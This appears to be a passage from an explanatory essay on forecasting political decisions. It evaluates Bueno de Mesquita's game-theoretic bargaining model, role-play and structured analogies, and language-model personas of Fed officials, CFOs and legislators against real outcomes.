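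He also expects the model to work best where actors can coerce each other, and less well where the same people meet year after year and trade favours. He doesn't intend it for outcomes that market forces alone determine.

### The CIA's evaluation

The best-known evidence for the original model comes from Stanley Feder, who spent 20 years as a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Feder found the model accurate in about 90% of more than 1,700 cases. CIA analysts supplied the inputs. The questions included what Egypt's policy towards Israel would be, what the Philippines would do about American military bases, and who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran.

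Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out that the same evaluation found the analysts accurate about 90% of the time too. If so, the CIA could have asked the analysts instead of using the model. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half the result. Feder distinguished forecasts that were "on target" from those that hit the "bull's-eye", and the model hit the bull's-eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts. When the two disagreed, the model turned out to be right.

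That would be a large advantage, but it is hard to know how much of it comes from the game theory. *The New Nostradamus*, a forum post about a magazine profile of Bueno de Mesquita, quotes Feder's complaint that analysts were vague even when they were right. The model may hit more bull's-eyes because it produces a number rather than a vague prediction such as "limited cooperation". A weighted mean of the same analysts' inputs could hit bull's-eyes for the same reason, and Feder seems not to have compared the model with such a mean.

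Bueno de Mesquita concedes that he isn't sure exactly what the 90% means, because most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. The dates of the questions are also still classified, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were. One question was whether the August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. The coup lasted three days, and a forecast on the third day would have been much easier than one on the first. Feder was also experienced with the model. Bueno de Mesquita says in an interview quoted in the same forum discussion that Feder used it more than a thousand times at the CIA.

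### Tetlock's objections

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years measuring the accuracy of political experts, reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's book in *Reading tarot on K Street* (2009). He called the record impressive but doubted that it showed much. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita quotes the objections at length and answers them.

Tetlock noted that a 90% hit rate is no achievement for someone predicting no rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita answered with a list of 18 questions from the CIA work, nearly all on matters governments were arguing about at the time. He also pointed to hundreds of forecasts he and others had published, or had accepted for publication, before the outcome was known. In *The Predictioneer's Game*, for example, he predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 would fail, when most commentators were more hopeful.

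The list shows that the questions were important, but their answers may still have been easy to predict. Always predicting no change can score well, as it did with the Fed's interest rates. To judge the model, outsiders would need to know how often it predicted a change and how often those predictions were right.

Tetlock also warned about false alarms, since a forecaster who always predicts war will never miss a war but will often be wrong. Bueno de Mesquita responded mainly with a test on changes of government, described below.

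For a forecaster, the most important objection to Bueno de Mesquita's model is that individual experts aren't hard to beat. In Tetlock's research, the average expert did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Averaging several experts usually beats most of them, so the model's accuracy might come from the averaging. Bueno de Mesquita called this the telling challenge and agreed that only comparisons with other methods could settle the question.

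Tetlock also had a more theoretical doubt. The *Financial Times* asked readers to guess a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If the others guess at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is 22, and so on down to zero, which is the game-theoretic solution. Tetlock gives the actual answer as about 18.

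Bueno de Mesquita replied that readers were trying to win a prize rather than solve a puzzle. Anyone who guessed zero would expect to share the prize with many others, so a clever reader might guess a little higher. That is plausible, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance how many steps ahead readers would think. The same problem affects any model of how leaders anticipate one another.

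The argument resumed in 2011, in the debate that followed Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. The economist Robin Hanson said that, as far as he knew, Bueno de Mesquita had never entered an open contest against forecasters using many different methods. Bueno de Mesquita replied that he had won a contest organised by a US defence agency in 2003, in which about six teams forecast al Qaeda's tactics and targets over two years. Hanson gave him credit for taking part but noted that all the entrants used quantitative methods, so the contest didn't show whether well-informed generalists could have done as well. Bueno de Mesquita had also put his software online for other academics to test and sent Tetlock dozens of his students' forecasts.

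### Tests on European Union decisions

The most thorough public test of these models used European Union decisions. *The European Union Decides* (2006) compared several models' forecasts with what the EU decided on 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals for EU laws. For each issue, experts placed the 15 member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and rated how much each cared about it. An error of 20 means that a forecast missed by a fifth of the scale.

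In one of the book's chapters, *Evaluating political decision-making models*, the political scientist Christopher Achen found that the weighted mean did as well as or better than all the more elaborate models. It still wasn't very accurate, typically missing by 17 to 27 points depending on the legislative procedure, according to Golub (2020) in *Power in the European Union*. Achen also found that an unweighted average of the positions did just as well as the weighted mean.

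The same project independently tested Bueno de Mesquita's original model, which performed poorly. *Evidence with insight*, the book's closing chapter by Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, reports that the model did only a little better than models based on formal voting rules and much worse than the weighted mean. In a smaller EU study in 1994, the model had done about as well as its rivals or slightly better, but the chapter attributes that result to luck.

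Bueno de Mesquita then ran both his models on the same data. He gave every actor equal influence, on the grounds that EU members treat one another more or less as equals. Salience alone therefore determines the weights in the mean and median. The table shows the average error.

| | 9 issues with flexibility data | 37 issues with no existing EU policy | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
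| Weighted mean | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |
| Weighted median | 29.4 | 19.8 | 28.2 |
| Original model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |

On the full set, the newer model was far better than the original one but no better than the weighted mean. A rival model by Schneider, Finke and Bailer beat both, with an average error of 19.5. It predicts the outcome that maximises the product of all the actors' gains over having no agreement, giving more weight to actors who care more.

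The newer model was at a disadvantage on the 162 issues because nobody had collected data on flexibility for them, so Bueno de Mesquita set every actor's flexibility at 50. He had expert estimates of flexibility for nine other issues, and the newer model came first on those. When he replaced the estimates with 50, the model's average error on the nine issues rose from 8.9 to about 22, nearly twice that of the weighted mean.

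Flexibility is therefore either very informative or very influential in the model, and nine issues are too few to tell which. The comparison was also uneven, because the weighted mean did not use the flexibility estimates. A forecaster could easily include them by giving less weight to more flexible actors. In the carbon tax example, if the prime minister's flexibility is 10, the environment minister's is 50, and the other two actors' is 60, multiplying each actor's weight by (100 − flexibility)/100, which is 0.9 for the prime minister, lowers the weighted mean from $47 to $37. A fair test of the game would compare it with a weighted mean adjusted in this way.

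Bueno de Mesquita also argued that most EU decisions are too cooperative for his models, so he singled out the 37 issues on which the EU had no existing policy, expecting harder bargaining there. The newer model beat the weighted mean by 2.5 points on these issues, but that gap could well be chance, because the errors had a standard deviation of about 25 points across issues. The median errors of the two were almost the same, at 8.2 and 8.6, and the weighted median forecast had the lowest median error, at 5.0.

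He got a better result when he used a regression to select the forecasts that best explained the outcomes. On the 37 issues, and on the 111 that involved new laws rather than amendments, the regression kept the newer model and dropped the weighted mean. But on all 162 issues, it kept only the weighted mean.

### Exact hits and average errors

The ranking of the methods can depend on the scoring rule. On a yes-or-no issue, where the only positions are 0 and 100, a weighted mean will almost never be exactly right. A model that picks one side often will be, but it will miss by the full 100 points when it picks the wrong side.

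Both effects appeared in 35 disputes over the EU's budget rules between 1997 and 2013. A model based on formal voting procedures, which assumed that failing to agree would be very costly, came closer than the weighted mean in 18 disputes and did worse in 11. But its average error was slightly larger (20.0 points against 18.5) because its misses were large. Counting bull's-eyes, as Feder did, and averaging errors, as Achen did, could therefore rank methods differently even on identical questions.

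A forecaster who needs a probability also has to account for the size of the errors. Suppose the weighted mean for the carbon tax is $47.4. If forecasts miss by 22.5 points on average and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the tax will exceed $50 is about 46%, and the chance that it will exceed $80 is about 12%. A forecaster who treated $47 as precise would be far too confident that the tax will stay below $50.

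### Why a simple average does well

Schneider and colleagues attribute the weighted mean's success to how EU governments bargain. These governments try to agree unanimously even when a majority could legally impose its will. Alliances change from issue to issue, so a government that loses today may be a useful ally next month, which gives the others a reason to make concessions to it. Schneider and colleagues add that Achen, in an earlier chapter of the same book, showed mathematically that when everyone bargains this way, the result should be close to the weighted mean.

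If that is right, the mean should do worse where actors don't expect to need one another again, as in a hostile takeover or a civil war. The EU data can't show whether it does. They also include only proposals that became law, as Schneider and colleagues note, so they leave out disputes in which compromise failed.

The experts' estimates may be a bigger problem than the formula. Golub reports that when a researcher asked 15 practitioners to rate each member state's power from 0 to 100, their ratings ranged from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg and from 0 to 80 for Austria. If experts disagree this much about governments whose votes are public, their ratings of generals or party factions are unlikely to be better.

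Golub then had a computer search for the power scores that would have made the weighted mean most accurate. On 56 issues that the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments decided together, the best scores cut the average error from 27.3 to 19.4, but they gave Britain, France, Germany and Italy no power. On another 55 issues, where governments only had to consult the Parliament, Germany was one of the more powerful states under the best scores. When Golub allowed only scores within the range the practitioners had given, the average error on the 56 issues was 22.9.

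The search was probably fitting chance to some extent, because it had 17 scores to adjust for each group of issues and they were set after the outcomes were known. Power may really shift this much between procedures, but Golub himself suggests that the strange results may point to faults in the model or the data. His work shows how much the results depend on scores that experts can't agree on, but it doesn't give forecasters better ones.

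### Forecasting democracy from 1980 data

Bueno de Mesquita's answer to Tetlock included a much longer forecast. Using data from 1980 on about 100 countries, he had the newer model predict how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. A country's position was its score from Polity, a dataset that rates political systems, converted to a 0–100 scale. Its influence was the size of its economy. He estimated salience partly from the risk that the country's leader would lose power, and flexibility from selectorate theory. Each round of bargaining stood for one year.

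The rival forecast was that every country would keep its 1980 score. The table shows the average error in points.

| | 1981–1990 | 1991–2000 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| No change since 1980 | 8 | 26 | 29 |

For the first ten years, the newer model's errors were twice as large as those of a forecast of no change. After that it did better. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is that the model was early, predicting changes that came only with the end of the Cold War. But someone who relied on it in 1980 would have had worse forecasts for a decade. Even in the 1990s, the no-change forecast had a smaller typical error, 10 points against the model's 15.

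He ran the test in 2010. The model used only 1980 data, but he knew what had happened since, and his rule for estimating flexibility came from work published in 2009. Nothing suggests that he adjusted anything to fit, but the test is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 1980 would have been. The end of the Cold War also pushed dozens of countries towards democracy within a few years, so the later results are closer to one large success than to 100 separate ones.

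To answer the point about false alarms, Bueno de Mesquita checked the model's predictions of whether each of 98 countries would change at all. The model was right about 90, predicted six changes that didn't happen, and missed two that did. Predicting change for every country would have been right 72 times.

A simpler rule might have matched the model, however. The model predicted no change for 22 countries, and the published data list exactly 22 countries with the top democracy score in 1980. The flexibility rule gives each of those top scorers a value of zero, meaning that they won't move. If the two groups are the same, as they probably are, then predicting that full democracies would stay as they were and all other countries would change would also have been right 90 times, without modeling any bargaining.

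### What the game adds to the inputs

Gardner and Tetlock wanted to take the model apart to see what each piece contributes. In Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita answered that he wasn't sure what this would achieve, because the parts of a game interact, but he was happy to leave it to impartial judges. A forecaster can't remove half of a game and expect the rest to work, but can compare the whole game with the weighted mean, which uses only the game's inputs.

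By that measure, most of the useful information seems to be in the inputs. To fill in the table, a forecaster has to list everyone who matters, ask what each of them wants and notice who isn't paying attention. Bueno de Mesquita asks his experts only for such facts, not for predictions, which may keep their hopes and theories out of the result. A forecaster can do all of this with a spreadsheet, whereas Bueno de Mesquita's consulting firm charged at least $50,000 for a project covering two issues, according to *The New Nostradamus*.

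The case for using the game is stronger when an average can't answer the question. A weighted mean always produces a compromise, so it can't predict that talks will collapse, that a coalition partner will walk out or that a government will attack. The newer model can, because its possible outcomes include coercion and costly clashes. It can also show who is likely to challenge whom, and how that would change if the prime minister cared more about the tax. Feder valued the original model partly for what-if questions like these. He reported that he and his colleagues had foreseen the collapse of several governments from forecasts in which the predicted policy was far from a leader's position.

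The EU tests provide little evidence about these uses because they scored only the final policy on proposals that passed. A better test would take disputes that might break down and compare the game's probability of breakdown with the base rate for similar disputes. It would need many cases, since breakdowns are fairly rare and a few lucky forecasts could make any method look good.

For an ordinary policy dispute, the weighted mean is the sensible starting point. A forecaster should ask several experts separately for the inputs and check how much the forecast changes with their estimates. A different forecast from the game is not in itself a reason to prefer the game. On the 99 EU issues where the newer model and the weighted mean disagreed, the mean performed better overall, although the newer model did better on issues that were new or had no existing policy. It makes sense to move towards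 the game's forecast when the actors can seriously harm one another and the experts know who will refuse to compromise.

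## Role-play, analogies and simulated leaders

A forecaster who doubts the bargaining formulas can have people act out a dispute or look for similar disputes that have already ended. More recently, researchers have asked language models to answer as particular leaders would. All of these methods depend on a good description of who is involved and what is at stake, but none needs scores for position, influence and salience.

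### How the methods work

In *role thinking*, one person working alone reads about a conflict, tries to imagine how each party sees it, and predicts what the parties will decide. This is the usual advice for avoiding mirror-imaging, and Sherman Kent's critics thought his analysts should have done it before the Cuban missile crisis.

In *simulated interaction*, several people play the parties involved. Each reads a description of the situation and of a role, then they meet and negotiate in character. The decision they reach is the forecast, so the players don't have to make predictions themselves.

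In the *structured analogies* method, experts list as many similar cases as they can remember, rate how similar each one is to the present case, and match each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes now. An administrator then works out the forecast from their answers (*Structured analogies in forecasting*).

Suppose an expert wants to know whether an airline's pilots will strike, and thinks of three earlier disputes. The closest, which she rates 8 out of 10 for similarity, ended in a settlement. The other two, rated 5 and 4, ended in strikes. Going by the closest case gives a forecast of a settlement, while adding up the ratings for each outcome gives a forecast of a strike, by 9 to 8. The administrator should therefore choose which rule to use before seeing the expert's answers.

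When experts list analogies, they include only the cases that come to mind, and strikes are probably easier to remember than quiet settlements, so the list is not a reference class.

### Tests on real conflicts

Much of the evidence comes from Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School and Kesten Green, who also questioned the CIA's figures for Bueno de Mesquita's model. They gave participants disguised descriptions of real conflicts, each with a list of decisions the parties might have made, and counted how often participants using each method picked the actual decision.

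One of these conflicts, Water Dispute, took place in 1975. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow into Iraq, a dry country that depended on the river. Both countries were military dictatorships allied with the Soviet Union and were massing troops on the border. Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate. The possible answers were that Iraq would declare war, that Iraq would bomb the dam, or that Syria would voluntarily release more water. Iraq neither declared war nor bombed the dam.

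The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for eight conflicts, as reported in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005).

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players against team owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
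| Appliance maker seeking to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers divided over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputing her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

(The working paper, Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, gives the students' average as 32%.)

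The players in the simulations were also students, so they had no more expertise than the students who gave their opinion. The players beat the game theorists in every conflict, by 15 to 52 percentage points. Game theorists with more than five years' experience did no better than newer ones, and those who spent longer on the problem did no better either.

Few people would have expected this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green asked 77 people how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median answers were 30% for students' judgement, 40% for simulated interaction and 50% for game theorists.

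On three of the conflicts, the students using their own judgement did much worse than guessing. Something in the descriptions must have drawn most of them to the same wrong answer, so asking more students would not have helped. The errors in the simulations were less uniform. Green combined the simulations of each conflict and got an accurate forecast for seven of the eight.

Role thinking was barely more accurate than guessing. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested it on nine conflicts with 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones.

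### Why acting it out might help

In a negotiation, each side's actions depend on the other's. Someone thinking alone has to imagine the whole exchange, including how people react when they feel insulted or run short of time, while players in a simulation react to each other directly. Armstrong hypothesizes that the more realistically a method represents the situation, the better it forecasts.

The earliest test fits this explanation. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested forecasts of six conflicts, and game theorists averaged 37% accuracy. Armstrong pointed out that one of the six, about a drug company's policy, involved no interaction between parties, and that game theorists did better than role-players on it. Without that case, game theorists averaged 28%, no better than guessing, while role-players averaged 61%. Forecasters should therefore expect simulated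 interaction to help with a strike or a coalition negotiation, but not necessarily with a decision that a president makes alone.

Green also describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival companies before the market changed in 1999. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the results. A manager told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, but it suggests that people are least inclined to believe a simulation when its result is surprising, which is when it is most useful.

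### Turning simulations into a probability

A single simulation gives one decision rather than a probability, so a forecaster needs to run several. Two runs that end in the same decision are better evidence than one, but weaker evidence than two independent runs would be, because both sets of players read the same description. Based on Green's figures for each conflict, two runs that agree should be right between about 70% and 88% of the time. The rate would be about 70% if the wrong runs of a conflict all made the same mistake, and about 88% if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong answers.

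Role-playing can be informative even when only a minority of runs produce the actual outcome. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. The forecast chance that the contract would be cancelled was 12% from unaided judgement and 42% from role-playing. The contract was cancelled. Both methods had given an agreement the higher probability, but role-playing had a Brier score of 0.67, compared with 1.55 for unaided judgement (lower is better).

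The main drawback is the number of people needed. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003) reports that it took 492 participants to produce 105 simulated forecasts, or nearly five per forecast.

### What the analogies added

Structured analogies need fewer people than role-play. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, found that experts who used the method on eight conflicts were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Working together didn't improve accuracy, but it rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

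That 60% nearly matches the accuracy of simulated interaction, but the evidence for it is weaker. Green's thesis, which gives the overall figure as 45%, includes only 60 solo forecasts made with analogies, and experts with direct experience made only some of them. Those experts may also have understood this kind of conflict better to begin with. Still, it is sensible for a forecaster to prefer experts with direct experience, such as someone who has negotiated two mine closures over a professor who has read about 20.

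The method can't correct a biased choice of cases. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", looking for past alarms that resembled it. In a blog post titled *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Calling something an alarm suggests comparing it with other alarms, many of which people remember because they were false. Starting from "scientific findings about pollution" would have produced a different list.

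### How far to trust these results

Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If game theorists and simulations were equally good, the simulations would do better on all eight only once in 256 times. But these conflicts may not resemble the ones that matter to a forecaster. Three of the eight were employment disputes, and only one was between governments.

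Every participant also chose from a list of three to six decisions that included the real one. Outside an experiment, someone has to write that list and may leave out what actually happens. Few forecasters would have listed "the board dismisses Sam Altman" among the things OpenAI might do in November 2023, and role-players might not have thought of it either.

Disguising the conflicts kept people from remembering what happened, but it also kept experts from using what they knew about the people involved. A specialist on Syria reading Water Dispute couldn't draw on years of watching Syria's president. The tests therefore compare methods for forecasters who know only what is in the description. They don't show that five students would forecast better than someone who has followed a leader for a decade.

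The descriptions may also have hinted at the outcomes. Green based his description of the telephone takeover partly on an article published after the companies had reached a deal, and for the pay dispute he interviewed the three main people involved. A writer who knows the outcome may include the details that turned out to matter. Such hints would help every method, so they can't easily explain the gap in accuracy between methods, but all the percentages may be higher than they would be in live forecasting.

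Finally, the same few people did most of this work. Armstrong had already used four of the original six conflicts in his own research. He told Green that the journal would accept Green's first paper if Green answered the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong also published a favourable assessment of the paper and became Green's co-author. He was open about all this. He also acknowledged that the experimenters expected role-playing to do well, and said it would be useful for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the tests.

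### Imagining another person's view, and asking for it

Psychologists have reached a similar conclusion about role thinking. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to take another person's perspective makes them better at judging what that person thinks or feels. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* reports that the instruction didn't make people more accurate, but talking to the other person did.

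In *Be Mindwise*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley argues that imagining the other side's view can even worsen a conflict by driving the sides further apart, and that understanding comes from asking and listening. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people read minds, also recommends asking as the most widely effective method. It adds that people seem largely unable to tell whether the method they are using works. An analyst's feeling that he has finally understood how Putin thinks is therefore weak evidence that he has.

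Asking leaders what they will do is most useful when they gain nothing by misleading the listener, as in the confidential surveys of finance chiefs. A leader planning an invasion has a reason to lie, whereas a spouse asked which film she would like to see usually has none. When a leader has a reason to lie, a forecaster can instead ask people who have worked for the leader or negotiated with them. These people may be sincerely wrong, as Russian diplomats were when they told the French there would be no large invasion. For leaders who won't answer at all, researchers have begun to question simulated versions of them.

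### Personas built from a leader's record

A *persona* is a description or record of a real person that a researcher gives to a language model so that it answers as that person would. The researcher collects the person's dated speeches, votes or survey answers. For each question, software finds the few past statements closest to it in meaning and adds them to the question, usually with a short biography, before the model answers. This requires no retraining, so a researcher can build personas for a whole committee from one model and many records.

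A simulated leader's answers tend to be fluent and in character, which makes them easy to overrate. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies of simulated agents, 15 of which judged the agents on plausibility alone. To find out whether a persona can forecast, researchers have to compare its answers with what the real person said or did.

That comparison is difficult because a language model may have read about the outcome during training, which can affect its answer without any sign in the text. Green could leave out participants who recognised a conflict. Suppose a model remembers what happened in 30% of the test cases and gets half of the others right. It will score 65% on the test (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50), but only 50% on decisions that haven't happened yet.

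Knowledge of the outcome can also reach the model through the documents it reads. A transcript may carry the date of a meeting even if it became public years later. A web search may return a page that was updated after the decision. The safest test uses only decisions made after the model's training data ends, and only documents that were public before each decision.

### Simulating the Federal Reserve

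Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to build personas for 17 of the 19 policymakers at the US Federal Reserve. They extracted 24,333 statements from speeches, testimony, press conferences and meeting transcripts going back to 2006. For each past meeting, they gave the personas the latest figures for inflation, unemployment and the interest rate, and asked 30 questions about monetary policy. They then measured whether each answer was closer to typical arguments for higher or lower rates, and averaged the results into an index.

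A simple statistical rule, fitted only to earlier meetings, turned the index into a forecast of a rise, a cut or no change. The table shows how often this and other methods were right about the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Repeat the previous decision | 78% |
| Persona index | 69% |
| Taylor rule | 53% |
| Ask each persona how it would vote | 53% |
| Always predict no change | 47% |

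The index predicted the Fed's decisions better than the Taylor rule did, but worse than simply assuming the Fed would repeat its previous decision. That assumption fails whenever the Fed changes course, which it did seven times. The index got two of those seven right, but it never predicted a cut, although the Fed made six.

GPT-4o mini's training data end in late 2023, and on later meetings the index did no better than always predicting no change. So the evidence that it can forecast comes from meetings whose results may have been in the training data. Helm and Dassori also measured the effect of a dating error. The Fed publishes its transcripts five years after each meeting, and when they dated the transcripts to the meetings instead of to their release, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%.

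The personas may still contain some useful information. The index tended to move about nine months before the interest rate did, and this pattern also held after the training data ended. But interest rates changed direction only a few times in the period, and Jerome Powell was chair throughout. The study also didn't compare the index with futures prices, which are the standard benchmark.

### Simulating finance chiefs

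The best evidence that a persona can capture something about an individual comes from surveys. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a particular date and rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They compared its ratings with 6,075 from real CFOs at listed companies between 2002 and 2025. This tested whether the model could predict what executives would say, not what the economy or their companies would do.

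Its accuracy depended mainly on whether it had the person's own earlier answers. Its ratings explained about 10% of the variation in the real ones for executives answering for the first time, 33% with one to three earlier answers, and 49% with more than three. If answers vary as much within each group as they do overall, the typical error falls from about 17 points with no earlier answers to about 13 with more than three.

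Because those groups contain different executives, the researchers also varied the information given about the same people. A company profile, a web search, or both explained about 10%. The person's past answers alone explained 31%, and adding everything else raised this only to 38%.

The model seems to have done more than repeat those answers, although the prompt included the person's average. Its ratings still helped predict the real ones after the researchers allowed for the average optimism at each company, the general mood in each quarter and the person's last answer. They were worse at predicting how much executives expected their own company's revenue to grow, explaining only 7% of the variation.

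This test has unusually good protection against leakage. Individual answers to the survey are never published, and Duke University's contract with OpenAI keeps them out of training, so the model can't have memorised them. The researchers also told the model to ignore anything after each survey date. They checked for leakage using the survey of early 2020, just before the pandemic, and found that the model's optimism hadn't fallen. They acknowledge that indirect leakage is still possible, because training data about what happened in 2008 may affect the model's answers despite the instruction to ignore later events.

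The 10% figure is more relevant for forecasting a president, because few leaders answer the same question every quarter for years. The closest equivalents are probably votes and interest rate decisions, which forecasters can already predict quite well from past choices without a language model.

### Separate agents or one model

If acting out a conflict helps people, it might help language models too. GPS-Bench, a set of tests built from the public record of AI policies, compares several ways of having models do this. The test policies date from 2024 onwards, while the training data of the main model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, end in September 2021. Le and colleagues also ran newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data may have included some of the outcomes.

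One task was to predict whether a policy would help or harm each of the parties it affected, such as chipmakers, regulators and consumers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "help" and "harm".

| How the model worked | Score |
|---|---|
| One model considers all the parties together | 0.77 |
| A separate agent for each party | 0.65 |
| Separate agents, revising once after seeing the others' answers | 0.64 |
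| Separate agents, after three rounds of messages | 0.70 |

Separate agents did worse, apparently because each overlooked the others. A rule that harms the companies selling a product may help their rivals and customers, which is easier to notice when all the parties are considered together. When the task was to identify the parties a policy affected, agents also claimed to be affected far more often than they were.

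In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports, ten agents sent each other 270 arguments over ten rounds, and none changed its position. In another version, 13 agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese party. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. A forecaster could therefore have got either result by changing one instruction.

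This doesn't contradict Green's findings, because the tasks were different. His players had to reach a decision together, which he compared with the real one. The scores here concern who gains and loses from a policy, which one well-informed observer can work out without negotiation. Nobody seems to have run Green's conflicts with language models, and a fair test would be hard now that his descriptions and results are online.

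One GPS-Bench result, on predicting whether a policy would be adopted, shows how easily leakage can inflate the score of a complicated method. The version with several agents scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues mark it as contaminated and treat it only as an upper limit. Predicting from the jurisdiction alone scored 0.86. A single model that saw only the policy scored 0.80, and adding the events leading up to the policy raised this to 0.89.

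### Legislators' votes and reasons

Legislators should be good subjects for personas, since they leave long records and vote often. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, cite a 2025 study by Kreutner and colleagues that simulated voting in the European Parliament without giving the model any worked examples. The model's predictions scored 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to more common votes. Most legislators vote with their party most of the time, so the score means little until someone compares it with a forecast that every member will follow the party line, or with the simple left-to-right positions that correctly classify 83% of votes in the US Congress.

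Lucau and Voicu gave six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the contents of 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the most likely official justification for each. A language model acting as judge rated the best three above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real document. The models did well on routine laws, such as those implementing European directives, but produced plausible but unfounded justifications for proposals with unusual political origins.

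This is a serious weakness for forecasting from incentives, because forecasters most need help with unusual decisions. People find an event more likely when it comes with a motive, as in Tversky and Kahneman's businessman example, and a language model can supply a convincing motive for almost any decision. A forecaster can guard against this by also asking the model why the leader would do the opposite. If both explanations are equally persuasive, neither should change the forecast.

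### When a description adds nothing

Many people who use personas write only a short description, such as "you are a cautious central banker". Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested whether such descriptions improve economic forecasts. They had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters as each of 2,368 invented economic experts. They also had it answer each round 100 times with no description. The descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy.

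The personas' forecasts also varied little. Human forecasters' predictions of current-year inflation typically had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for the personas. Polling 2,000 such personas gives something close to one opinion repeated 2,000 times, so their agreement is not a sign of certainty.

None of the descriptions behind this finding was of a real person, and a study by Hansen and colleagues of the survey's American equivalent found that forecasts got worse without personas. But GPS-Bench also supports the finding. Detailed profiles of each party's interests raised the score of two models and cut DeepSeek-V3's from 0.61 to 0.45, while examples of how parties had behaved before gave better and more consistent results. Together with the finance chiefs' survey, this suggests giving a model a leader's past decisions and answers, with their dates, rather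 than a character sketch.

Most of these tests used models that were well behind the best ones by late 2026. That is partly deliberate, since an old model can't know about recent events, but it means the results may understate what current models can do. Testing a current model fairly requires forecasts of decisions that nobody has made yet. Le and colleagues have set aside 68 dated predictions about pending policies, which they plan to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

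## Whether thinking about incentives improves accuracy

Bargaining models, role-play and personas all depend on someone working out what each leader wants. Hardly anyone has tested whether forecasters who do this are more accurate than those who don't. The most direct evidence comes from four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

### An hour of training

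*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that ran through all four tournaments. The researchers' team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not. Each year the forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers analysed only people who answered more than 30.

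The training took less than an hour. The table gives average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

In the first two years, the training covered subjects such as base rates, common biases, and best and worst cases. In year three, the researchers added advice about politics and named the full list CHAMPS KNOW, with one letter for each of its ten principles. The K principle, "know the power players and their preferences", drew partly on selectorate theory and was the closest the training came to incentive analysis.

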